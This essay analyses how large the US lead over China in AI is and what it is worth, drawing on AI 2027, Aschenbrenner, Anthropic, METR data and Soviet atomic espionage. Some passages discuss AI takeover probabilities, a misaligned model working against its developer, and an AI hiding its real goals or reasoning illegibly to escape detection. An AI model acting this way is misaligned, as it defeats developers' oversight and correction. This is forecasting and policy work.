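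Press reports often express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, citing Stanford's annual AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet China Daily, gives about 3% in October. These percentages are a poor measure of the gap in time, because the leader cannot score above 100% on an easy test. A follower can close most of the gap on that test without getting any closer on harder work.

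User rankings have a similar problem. On the website Arena, people see two anonymous answers and say which they prefer. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's best model had 1,527 points in late November and Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, had 1,488. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Google's answer about 56% of the time. This small gap in preference doesn't show that Kimi K3 could do nearly as much difficult research.

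### Released and internal models

All these estimates are based on AI models that outsiders could test. A company may have used a model internally for months before outsiders had access, so the true lead may be longer.

The AI Futures Project judged OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek to be longer than the month between the releases of o1 and R1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. R1 also scored slightly lower than o1 on Epoch AI's index, 139 to 143. DeepSeek didn't come within a point of o1 until it updated R1 in late May 2025, five months after o1's full release.

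The length of a lead can depend on the date it is counted from. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but gave it only to selected users, then released the nearly equal Fable 5 more widely in June. If Chinese models continued on their trend, scaling01 expected them to match Mythos Preview in March 2027. The lead would then be about 12 months counting from internal use, 11 from the announcement and nine from the wider release.

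A forum comment titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* makes a similar adjustment. Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index two months after Opus 4.6 came out, which suggests a gap of two months or less. The commenter puts the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February and Moonshot probably released K2.6 soon after finishing it. The claim about Moonshot is a guess, and Chinese companies may also have better models they haven't released.

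In July, scaling01 also suspected that American companies were holding back stronger models, including GPT-6. OpenAI had released GPT-6 models by late October, which fits that suspicion but doesn't show when they were ready.

### Gaps among American companies

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind. The actual gaps have mostly been shorter. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores to show how long other companies took to come within a point of two leading models. The last Chinese figure relies on scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3.

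| Model to match | American competitors | First Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Google and Anthropic: about 3.5 months each | About 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | OpenAI: 3 weeks; Anthropic: 2.5 months; Meta: 4.5 months | No more than 8 months |

The leader also changes quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 after 16 days. According to 凤凰网, Google led Arena's ranking in November 2026, with Meta 16 points behind and Anthropic 24.

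These figures also compare releases, so a company could be further ahead internally. Even so, they look closer to OpenBrain's one-month lead in the AI Futures Project's alternative story than to the three to nine months in *AI 2027*.

### Assumed and measured leads

The assumed leads in the scenarios usually include internal models, while the measured ones cover only models that outsiders could test.

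| Source | Situation | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Labs protect their secrets | One to two years or more |
| Aschenbrenner | Secrets leak | One to two months |
| Anthropic | 2028, with tighter controls | 12 to 24 months |
| Anthropic | 2028, without them | A few months |
| *AI 2027* | Mid-2026, before the theft | Six months |
| *AI 2027* | August 2027, after the theft | Two months |
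| Epoch AI | Average, 2023 to 2025 | Seven months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Eight months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | Six months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

*AI 2027* put the lead at six months in mid-2026, before the theft. This matches CAISI's estimate for June, although counting internal models would probably make the real lead somewhat longer. Its two-month lead in 2027 is shorter than any of the broad measurements, as expected if a theft is needed to shorten the lead that much.

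The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic describes would be much longer than recent leads. The measured gap was that long in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. We can't tell from this whether chip controls and a ban on distillation could restore such a lead.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of one to two months is harder to judge. American labs did not lock down, and the lead stayed well above two months. Either fewer important secrets leaked than he feared, or the leaked secrets were worth less to China than he thought. The atomic bomb offers some evidence on the second possibility, because historians know a good deal about what Soviet spies stole and when the Soviet Union could use it.

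### How much time Soviet spies saved

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. By the strict definition of a lead, the United States was just over four years ahead.

Soviet spies obtained much of what a bomb designer would want. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Yet the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that spying saved only one to two years, and that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spying had saved at least 18 months. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951, which fits both estimates.

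Spying saved the Soviet Union only a modest amount of time because it had the design long before it had the fuel. In 1945 it knew of little good uranium ore on its own territory. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's supply and thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. But Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium in occupied Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific leader, thought saved about a year. The captured uranium may therefore have saved as much time as the low estimate for all the spying.

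The Soviet Union then opened or expanded mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. The project employed hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in mining, and many of them were prisoners. Its first reactor for making plutonium started up in June 1948, three years after Fuchs described the bomb.

The Manhattan Project took less than three years from Groves's appointment to the first test. The Soviet crash program had a proven design to copy and still took four, though the war had devastated much of the country. Britain took even longer. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, but it started its project later, spent less, and didn't test a bomb until October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. Industrial capacity and political priority seem to have mattered more than access to secrets.

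Some of the useful information was also public. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. Days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project that explained which ways of making the fuel had succeeded. The Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies in translation. Soviet leaders distrusted what their spies sent, so they had scientists check much of it by repeating the work.

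### What the atomic bomb can tell us about AI

The bomb design is the closest parallel to algorithmic secrets, because it was useless without uranium, much as a better training method is of limited use without chips. Groves's attempt to buy up uranium resembles American export controls on chips. The attempt slowed the Soviet Union at first, but Groves underestimated how quickly a determined government could find other supplies. China has likewise got around the controls by smuggling and renting chips, although advanced chips are much harder to produce than uranium ore is to mine.

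If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years out of five or six, it shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third. The same proportional reduction would take about one and a half to two and a half months off an eight-month lead in AI. Aschenbrenner expected leaked secrets to shrink a lead of one to two years by about 90%. Theft could have a larger effect in AI than it did for the bomb, because Chinese companies already have enough chips to train strong models and could apply a stolen method within weeks, while the Soviet Union had to build its mines and reactors first. But the history doesn't support a reduction as large as 90%.

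The comparison works much less well for stolen weights. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions for building a bomb, while a thief who takes a model's weights gets the finished product and can copy it at almost no cost. Stealing weights could therefore erase a lead the same day, which no theft of secrets did in the 1940s.

The Soviet Union also had a fixed goal. Once it could build a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, it could threaten terrible damage even though the United States had more and better weapons. A Chinese lab that matches an American model from eight months ago is still behind the current one, and if AI has sped up research in the meantime, the lab may be much further behind in capability.

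American officials also misjudged their own lead. In September 1949, just after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The government learned of the test when an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. AI companies release models that outsiders can test, so today's estimates of AI leads should be far better. If the leading companies in either country stopped releasing their best models, governments would again have to rely on spies and guesswork.

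## What a lead of a few months is worth

A follower that matches the leader's model from two months ago still has to make all the progress the leader has made since. That progress is small if people did the research at their usual speed, but it could equal several years of human research if AI did most of the work.

### From months of lead to months of progress

The conversion takes one multiplication and one division:

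distance = lead in months × leader's research multiplier

time to cover the distance = distance ÷ follower's research multiplier

Distance here means months of ordinary algorithmic progress, the kind researchers would make without AI help. The table gives this distance for a leader two months ahead. The third column uses Aschenbrenner's estimate that algorithms ordinarily improve by half an order of magnitude a year.

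| Leader's multiplier | Distance | Compute the leader now needs for the same result | Time to cover the distance at a multiplier of 10 | Time to cover it at half the leader's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 months | A quarter less | 9 days | 4 months |
| 10 | 20 months | A seventh as much | 2 months | 4 months |
| 25 | 50 months | Less than a hundredth as much | 5 months | 4 months |

At a multiplier of 1.5, a two-month lead is small enough that one good idea could close it. At 25, the same lead equals more than four years of ordinary research. A follower moving at half the leader's pace would take four months to reach the leader's present level whatever the multiplier, so it can't infer the multiplier from that delay.

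The gap in progress can therefore grow greatly even if the lag in months stays the same. The AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If DeepCent reached every level exactly two months after OpenBrain, and the multiplier rose steadily between the listed dates, the gap would be 3 months of ordinary progress in early 2026, 7 in March 2027, 35 in August and 59 in September.

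The multiplier leaves out chips, which provide about half of ordinary progress. At a multiplier of 25, total progress is therefore only 13 times the ordinary rate, so two months produce 26 months of ordinary progress instead of 50.

### Why the AI Futures Project expects a fast takeoff

So the value of a short lead depends on whether multipliers of 25 or more are realistic. The AI Futures Project divided takeoff into stages, guessed how long human researchers would need to complete each one alone, and shortened those estimates to account for help from AI. In the story, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August. It is vastly better than any human at AI research by November and at everything by December.

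Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers for those four milestones are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. If the multiplier climbs smoothly from each to the next, the three stages contain roughly 5, 24 and 70 years of human research. The scenario fits about a century of work into nine months, nearly all of it in the last two stages, which take four months. If the multiplier stayed at 25 after reaching it, those two stages would take almost four years.

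The argument for continued acceleration is that each better model also does better research, and a company can run more copies of it than it could hire researchers. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the AI Futures Project equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times faster. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better researcher than any human and thinking about 50 times faster. The project is far from sure of this pace and considers it plausible that 2027's progress could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

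### What could slow it down

The most common objection is that researchers have to wait for experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Engineers use a standard formula for this kind of limit:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. A multiplier of 50 requires AI to eliminate 98% of the total time, so it would have to cut the waiting as well, by choosing better experiments or learning as much from smaller ones.

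The AI Futures Project partly accounts for this limit. Agent-4's copies amount to about 15 million researchers working at human speed, but raise the multiplier only to 50. Critics who think experiments matter more would expect a smaller gain from the same workforce. No one can test either view yet, because no lab has had a workforce near that size.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose the first halving of the compute a model needs takes eight months, each halving doubles the research that AI can do, and each further halving requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second halving would take six months and the third four and a half, and progress would keep accelerating. If each halving instead required three times as much research as the last, the second would take a year and the third 18 months. A shortage of experiments makes this worse. If doubling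 the AI workforce produced only 1.4 times as much research, progress would slow down even in the first case, with the second halving taking about eight and a half months.

Diminishing returns can also help the follower. OpenBrain is making a year's progress every week, so it will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's basic design. A leader that hits such a limit has to wait for a new idea while its rivals catch up. Its lead could grow to several years of ordinary progress and shrink again within months.

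### What a share of the work does and doesn't imply

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the share of work Claude leads as one of three measures, alongside how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

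Claude's 26% share of the work is compatible with very different speedups. If Claude's share used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the whole job takes 74% as long, a speedup of 1.35. If Claude also doubles the speed of the further 64% of the work that it helps with, the speedup is 2.4. If Claude takes as long over its share as people did, there is no speedup. Researchers may also give Claude projects that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises its share without bringing the next model closer.

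The estimate does show how quickly Anthropic is handing work over to AI. It also shows that people still led about three quarters of the work, so limits on their time could still delay the rest.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide for similar reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more relevant test, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It did as well as the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI reproduced about 20% of the published results on one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. Both results show AI getting better at parts of research, but neither measures how much sooner the research gets done.

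Kwa, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that tests leading AI models), tried to infer the speedup from the growth in Anthropic's code. One reader explained that if researchers spent half their time on other work that they couldn't speed up, faster coding could at most double their useful output. A larger rise in code would then mean either that much of the extra code was worth little or that the other work had sped up too. Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusions.

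### The best measurement so far

METR had more direct evidence by November, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

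The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

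Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, which bears on the argument about experiments, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. He adds that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise the old pace.

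There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, when it found that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports revealed little, partly because the survey was small and people answer such questions inaccurately (METR, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two, but according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), one indicator in the company's private report implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

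METR measured total progress, so its figure of two is not a research multiplier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 and puts that five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If algorithms provide half of ordinary progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires a research multiplier of about 2.4. OpenBrain passes that level around the end of 2026, so this rougher method puts Anthropic two or three months ahead of the scenario instead of five.

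In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from around 2.4, which is the measured value, to 25 in about eight months. No one has observed a comparable increase.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly, first later and then earlier.

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story; Lifland's own median was 2030 |
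| July 2025 | Median for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later than before |
| December 2025 | Fully automated coding in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Fully automated coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, if no one deliberately slows down |

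The first change of direction came after *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as the story predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, around a year and a half instead of a year. They expected progress to be slower still before allowing for AI's help, because companies couldn't keep adding chips and staff at the same rate.

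Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecast dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) because AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected. They now estimated that the length of coding task an AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length AI would have to handle for full automation, from three years of a person's work to one.

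That method's weakness is that nobody knows what task length would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) began to prefer a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the speedup and project that the remainder will keep doubling at the same rate. For example, if programmers went from 1.5 to 2 times their unaided speed in six months, the remainder would have doubled from 0.5 to 1, and after another six months they would be working at 3 times their unaided speed.

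METR's report then moved the forecast more than any of this. Before the report, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by around the end of 2028. A takeoff in 2027 would come before China could make enough of its own chips, which restores the project's argument that America would win. But the new date depends heavily on one estimate from one company, and the same forecasters moved their dates by years in the other direction in 2025.

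The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research could produce many years of progress in months. It suggested that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, which now looks cautious. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, predicted very rapid progress very soon after METR's report was published, and thought AIs might take over within six to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These individual judgments allow for a takeoff of months or of several years.

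### What the present lead may be worth

Even a doubling of the pace of progress changes how to interpret the measured leads. In calendar time, the American lead shrank from Epoch AI's average of seven months to scaling01's 4.4 to 5.3 months in July 2026. But if the leading American companies now make 1.4 times as much progress per month as before, the current lead represents as much progress as 6 to 7 months did at the earlier pace, and the gap in capability has barely shrunk. If they make 1.9 times as much, the speedup METR measured for Anthropic, the lead represents 8 to 10 months at the earlier pace, and the gap has grown.

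The comparison is rough, since METR's data include unreleased models and scaling01's don't. Chinese companies also get some of the same speedup when they use American tools, as MiniMax did with Claude Code. An American company has an advantage in research speed only to the extent that its internal models are better than the ones its rivals can use.

Today, a two-month lead is worth perhaps three and a half months of ordinary total progress, or five months of algorithmic progress. That might bring a company customers or give a government a head start in finding software flaws, but it doesn't resemble the lead the story describes in August 2027.

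### From better models to power over a rival

A country with better AI still has to turn it into power over other countries. In *AI 2027*, American defense officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. The story never resolves either question. In the race ending, America has far better AI than China by mid-2028, but it doesn't win a war with China in either ending.

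A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed country would require some combination of the following. The times are rough judgments, since none of the scenarios works them out.

| What the leader would need to do | Plausible time with AI help | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the rival's military networks and disable them at the right moment | Weeks to months | AI attacks on simulated networks with no one defending them |
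| Design, test and build better weapons in large numbers | A year or more | How long earlier weapons took without advanced AI |
| Destroy, disable or intercept nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons | Unknown | Nothing |

Cyberattacks fit best within a lead of a few months. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies that find weaknesses faster than defenders can respond, and the Pentagon considers this a critical advantage. The AI Security Institute's tests make this kind of hacking plausible, since GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a hardened simulated network in hours. Military networks are harder to attack because some have no connection to the internet and people watch the important ones.

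The damage from a cyberattack may not last, either. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within hours by operating the equipment by hand. If a cyberattack blinded a rival's forces for only a day, the leader would need to be ready to act within that day.

New weapons take longer because designs still have to be tested and built. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron wasn't ready for combat until 2015. Superhuman engineers could shorten testing and construction, but they would still need factories, materials and time to find out what breaks.

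A long production process doesn't lengthen the lead. If both countries need a year to build a new weapon and one starts two months earlier, it will have the weapon to itself for two months. It would have longer if its rival couldn't work out the design or had fewer factories, but China manufactures more than the United States does. The value of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether the leader's AI can also speed up manufacturing. The argument that technology spreads slowly applies especially to manufacturing.

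In the 1991 war with Iraq, which Aschenbrenner uses as a comparison, the technological gap was at least 20 years, and soldiers had already trained with the weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. To fit 20 years of progress into a two-month lead, a country would have to progress 120 times faster than usual, and that progress would be in AI rather than in tanks or missiles.

Those weapons are the hardest obstacle. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, three warheads would get through, and if the chances are independent, the attacker would have only a 5% chance of stopping them all. To raise that to 90%, its chance of missing each warhead would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,800.

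Hendrycks and Khoja, who think superintelligence might let one country disarm the others, could reply that the chances are not independent. An AI that got into the rival's command system could disable many weapons at once, and one that learned to track submarines could find all of them. That is the most plausible way around deterrence, but the attacker could not rehearse it and could lose several cities if it made a single mistake. A president would have to trust an AI's assurance that the attack would work, perhaps within weeks of the AI being built.

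Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in small steps, which would make such a sudden disarming strike less plausible because the rival would have time to change its codes, move its missiles and put more submarines to sea. Aschenbrenner could answer that a multiplier in the hundreds would make possible capabilities that are hard to judge from today's military experience.

The sceptics have the better case at the research speeds METR has measured. A few months' lead at twice the ordinary pace might let a country spy on its rival and disrupt its networks, but would hardly let it ignore the rival's nuclear weapons. At 250 times the ordinary pace, neither side has any evidence. Governments may still act as if a few months were decisive, because proof could come too late to act on.

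## How the scenarios' conclusions change when the assumptions change

The main conclusions of Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and *AI 2027* depend on assumptions about theft, chips, sabotage and the speed of takeoff. The table shows the inferred effect on each conclusion of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Aschenbrenner: lock down to keep a long lead | Anthropic: restrict chips and distillation | *AI 2027*: a short lead makes a pause too costly |
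|---|---|---|---|
| China steals nothing | Flips: a lockdown gains nothing | Unchanged: its scenarios leave out weight theft | May flip: the lead is about six months |
| China steals repeatedly, including the newest model | Stronger, if a lockdown can still work | Flips for the lead in models, not for the lead in chips | Stronger against pausing alone, weaker against a joint pause |
| Takeoff is five times slower | Less urgent: labs have years to improve security | Holds until China makes enough chips | May flip: there is time for a treaty, but China may be ahead |
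| Takeoff comes in the 2030s | Less urgent, and secrecy may not be enough | Weaker, unless controls also hold back China's chipmakers | Flips on which country leads |
| Tighter chip controls | Little changed: he expected China to find the chips | Stronger | The lead grows, but OpenBrain may still not pause |
| Looser chip controls | Little changed | Flips | Flips if China pools its chips |
| Sabotage favors the attacker | Flips: rivals can cut a long lead short | Flips for the same reason | May flip: both countries slow down |

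### No theft, or several

Without the theft, America's lead in *AI 2027* should be about six months, as it was in mid-2026. If China failed to get the weights but kept its spies at OpenBrain, the lead would be between two and six months.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on theft. If China would steal nothing even from badly protected labs, locking them down would slow American research for no benefit.

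If China also stole Agent-4 in September 2027, America's lead in models would disappear, making it harder to argue that America should pause alone. But DeepCent would have a copy of the model that is working against OpenBrain. OpenBrain's safety team could tell Chinese researchers what it had found, and the researchers could repeat the tests on their own copy. A joint pause might become easier to agree on, because both governments would face the same danger and could check the same evidence.

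Repeated theft would also undo the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario. China would still have fewer chips, but its models would not be a year or more behind. Anthropic's policies would need to include security that could stop a state from stealing weights.

### Whether a six-month lead would pay for a pause

In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses about two months of progress when it shelves Agent-4 and goes back to Agent-3, in addition to the three months it spends on repairs. Those two months are roughly its whole lead over DeepCent. If its lead were six months, it would have about four left after the switch and could finish the repairs still slightly ahead. Its margin would be larger if DeepCent kept moving at half OpenBrain's pace.

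That answer depends on the repair taking only three months. Kokotajlo said in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that aligning superintelligence would probably take more than a year. A capable AI might hide its real goals until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on noticing and fixing each failure. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design. If he is right, a six-month lead is far too short, and even Aschenbrenner's two years might not be enough.

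Lifland sees more value in a short delay. He estimated the effects of several American policies as part of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a course of action rather than forecasting one. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) summarizes the estimates, which assume that the government starts trying each policy in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from fully automated coding to an AI capable of taking over.

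| American policy | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Domestic regulation buys more time | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Sabotage China and spend the longer lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
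| Agree on a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |

Lifland estimates that spending some of the lead lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Much of the gain presumably comes from the extra work on safety.

His co-authors disagree about the risk of an AI takeover under that policy. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Their estimates differ largely because they disagree about how hard AI is to align, so better information about China's progress wouldn't settle the disagreement.

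The conclusions also depend on whether the AI reasons in English. In *AI 2027*, the models have stopped doing so by the time OpenBrain becomes suspicious. The AI Futures Project says that if they still reasoned mostly honestly in English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. A team that could read Agent-4's plans might prove that it was misaligned, and perhaps fix it, with a much shorter lead.

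### Whether China forces the race

The claim that racing makes a misaligned AI more likely is separate from the claim that China forces America to race. The first assumes that a company in a hurry has less time to find and fix problems, which would be true even if all its competitors were American. The second depends on whether America would slow down if China weren't close behind.

Returning to Agent-3 and then spending three months on repairs would set OpenBrain back about five months. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind. If they advanced as fast as OpenBrain had, the closest would overtake it, but the furthest would not. OpenBrain's leaders would therefore have a reason to refuse a pause even if China had no AI industry.

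In AI 2027, the trailing American companies ask the government in July 2027 for rules to slow OpenBrain, but the President sides with OpenBrain. The President would have less reason to do so if the government weren't worried about China. The government could then make every American company pause at once, so that none of them gained on the others. China's main effect in the story is therefore to discourage the government from stopping a race that the companies would run anyway.

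Pressure between American companies has also appeared outside the scenario. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause at that point, and that the companies wanted the option to slow down later with support from a third party. This suggests the companies doubted they could slow down alone, though it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from American competitors and how much from China.

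China's government may also have a different goal for AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were trying to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI. If that is still true when an American company has to decide whether to pause, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, pausing will be less risky than the scenario's committee believes. But China's goal could change. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether Beijing races will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. A rapid American project with poor security would give Beijing two reasons to race, because AI would be advancing quickly and stealing the weights would make it easier to catch up.

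### If takeoff is five times slower

Stretching the events of 2027 over five years, which the AI Futures Project considers plausible, might not solve OpenBrain's shortage of time. If all AI research slowed equally, DeepCent's two-month lag would become ten months and a three-month repair would become 15, so the repair would still take 1.5 times as long as OpenBrain's lead.

A longer takeoff would help most with work that doesn't depend on the speed of AI research. A company could reach SL5 in the 12 months or so that Dean estimates and still have several years of takeoff left. Governments would also have time to negotiate a treaty and develop the equipment to verify it, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates would take one to two years. *AI 2027* leaves only about two months between China's approach on arms control and the committee's decision.

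China would gain time as well. Agent-2 would be OpenBrain's latest model for about five months instead of one, so once DeepCent got its stolen copy running, it could use it for about four months before OpenBrain had a newer model. Later thefts would also be more worthwhile. A three-month operation to copy Agent-3, which makes little sense if Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3, would make good sense if the gap were two and a half years.

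A slower takeoff would also extend into the period when China expects to have more of its own chips. If the events of 2027 took five times as long, the committee that meets in October 2027 would instead meet around October 2030. The AI Futures Project expects America's lead to have almost disappeared by then if Washington enforces its chip controls badly. The committee might find that DeepCent was level or already ahead. Its members could then no longer argue that a pause would give up America's lead, but they might be even more afraid of falling behind.

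### Chip controls and a takeoff in the 2030s

In "Why America Wins", the AI Futures Project says that chip enforcement could decide how long America stays ahead. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 that falls to "near zero in 2030". With strong enforcement, it expects a strong lead in 2027 that lasts until 2035 and beyond. The project would make enforcement the government's top priority, above even national defense.

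The cost would be small. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, had a budget of $200 million, and the AI Futures Project thought a few hundred million dollars more would be enough. It had rounded up generously from a think tank's $57 million proposal, which allotted $12 million to a register of AI chips and random inspections, and $45 million to modernizing the agency.

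The post bases these dates on when China could make large numbers of its own chips, but it doesn't calculate the lead. A rough comparison of new compute shows how much enforcement could matter. The middle column gives the Institute for Progress's projections for 2026. The comparison assumes that the leading American company gets two sevenths of America's new compute, as OpenBrain's share implies, and that China puts two thirds of its new compute into one project.

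| Policy | New American compute relative to China's | Leading American project's new compute relative to China's |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 13 times |
| Smuggling continues | 10 times | 4 times |
| Large legal sales to China | 2 times | 0.9 times |

With large legal chip sales to China, China's project would gain chips slightly faster than the leading American company, even though America as a whole would gain them twice as fast as China. That would reverse the *AI 2027* conclusion that chips keep OpenBrain ahead. But it would happen only if China pooled its chips, which it doesn't appear to have done so far. If the largest Chinese project got a fifth of the country's new compute, the leading American company would still gain nearly three times as much as that project.

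Delaying takeoff until the 2030s would have a similar effect to loosening the controls, because it would give China time to build its own industry, as the AI Futures Project accepts. The project's *AI 2040* assumes that, without intervention, AI research becomes fully automated in 2030. If America races in that scenario, superintelligence arrives in early 2031, and *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next.

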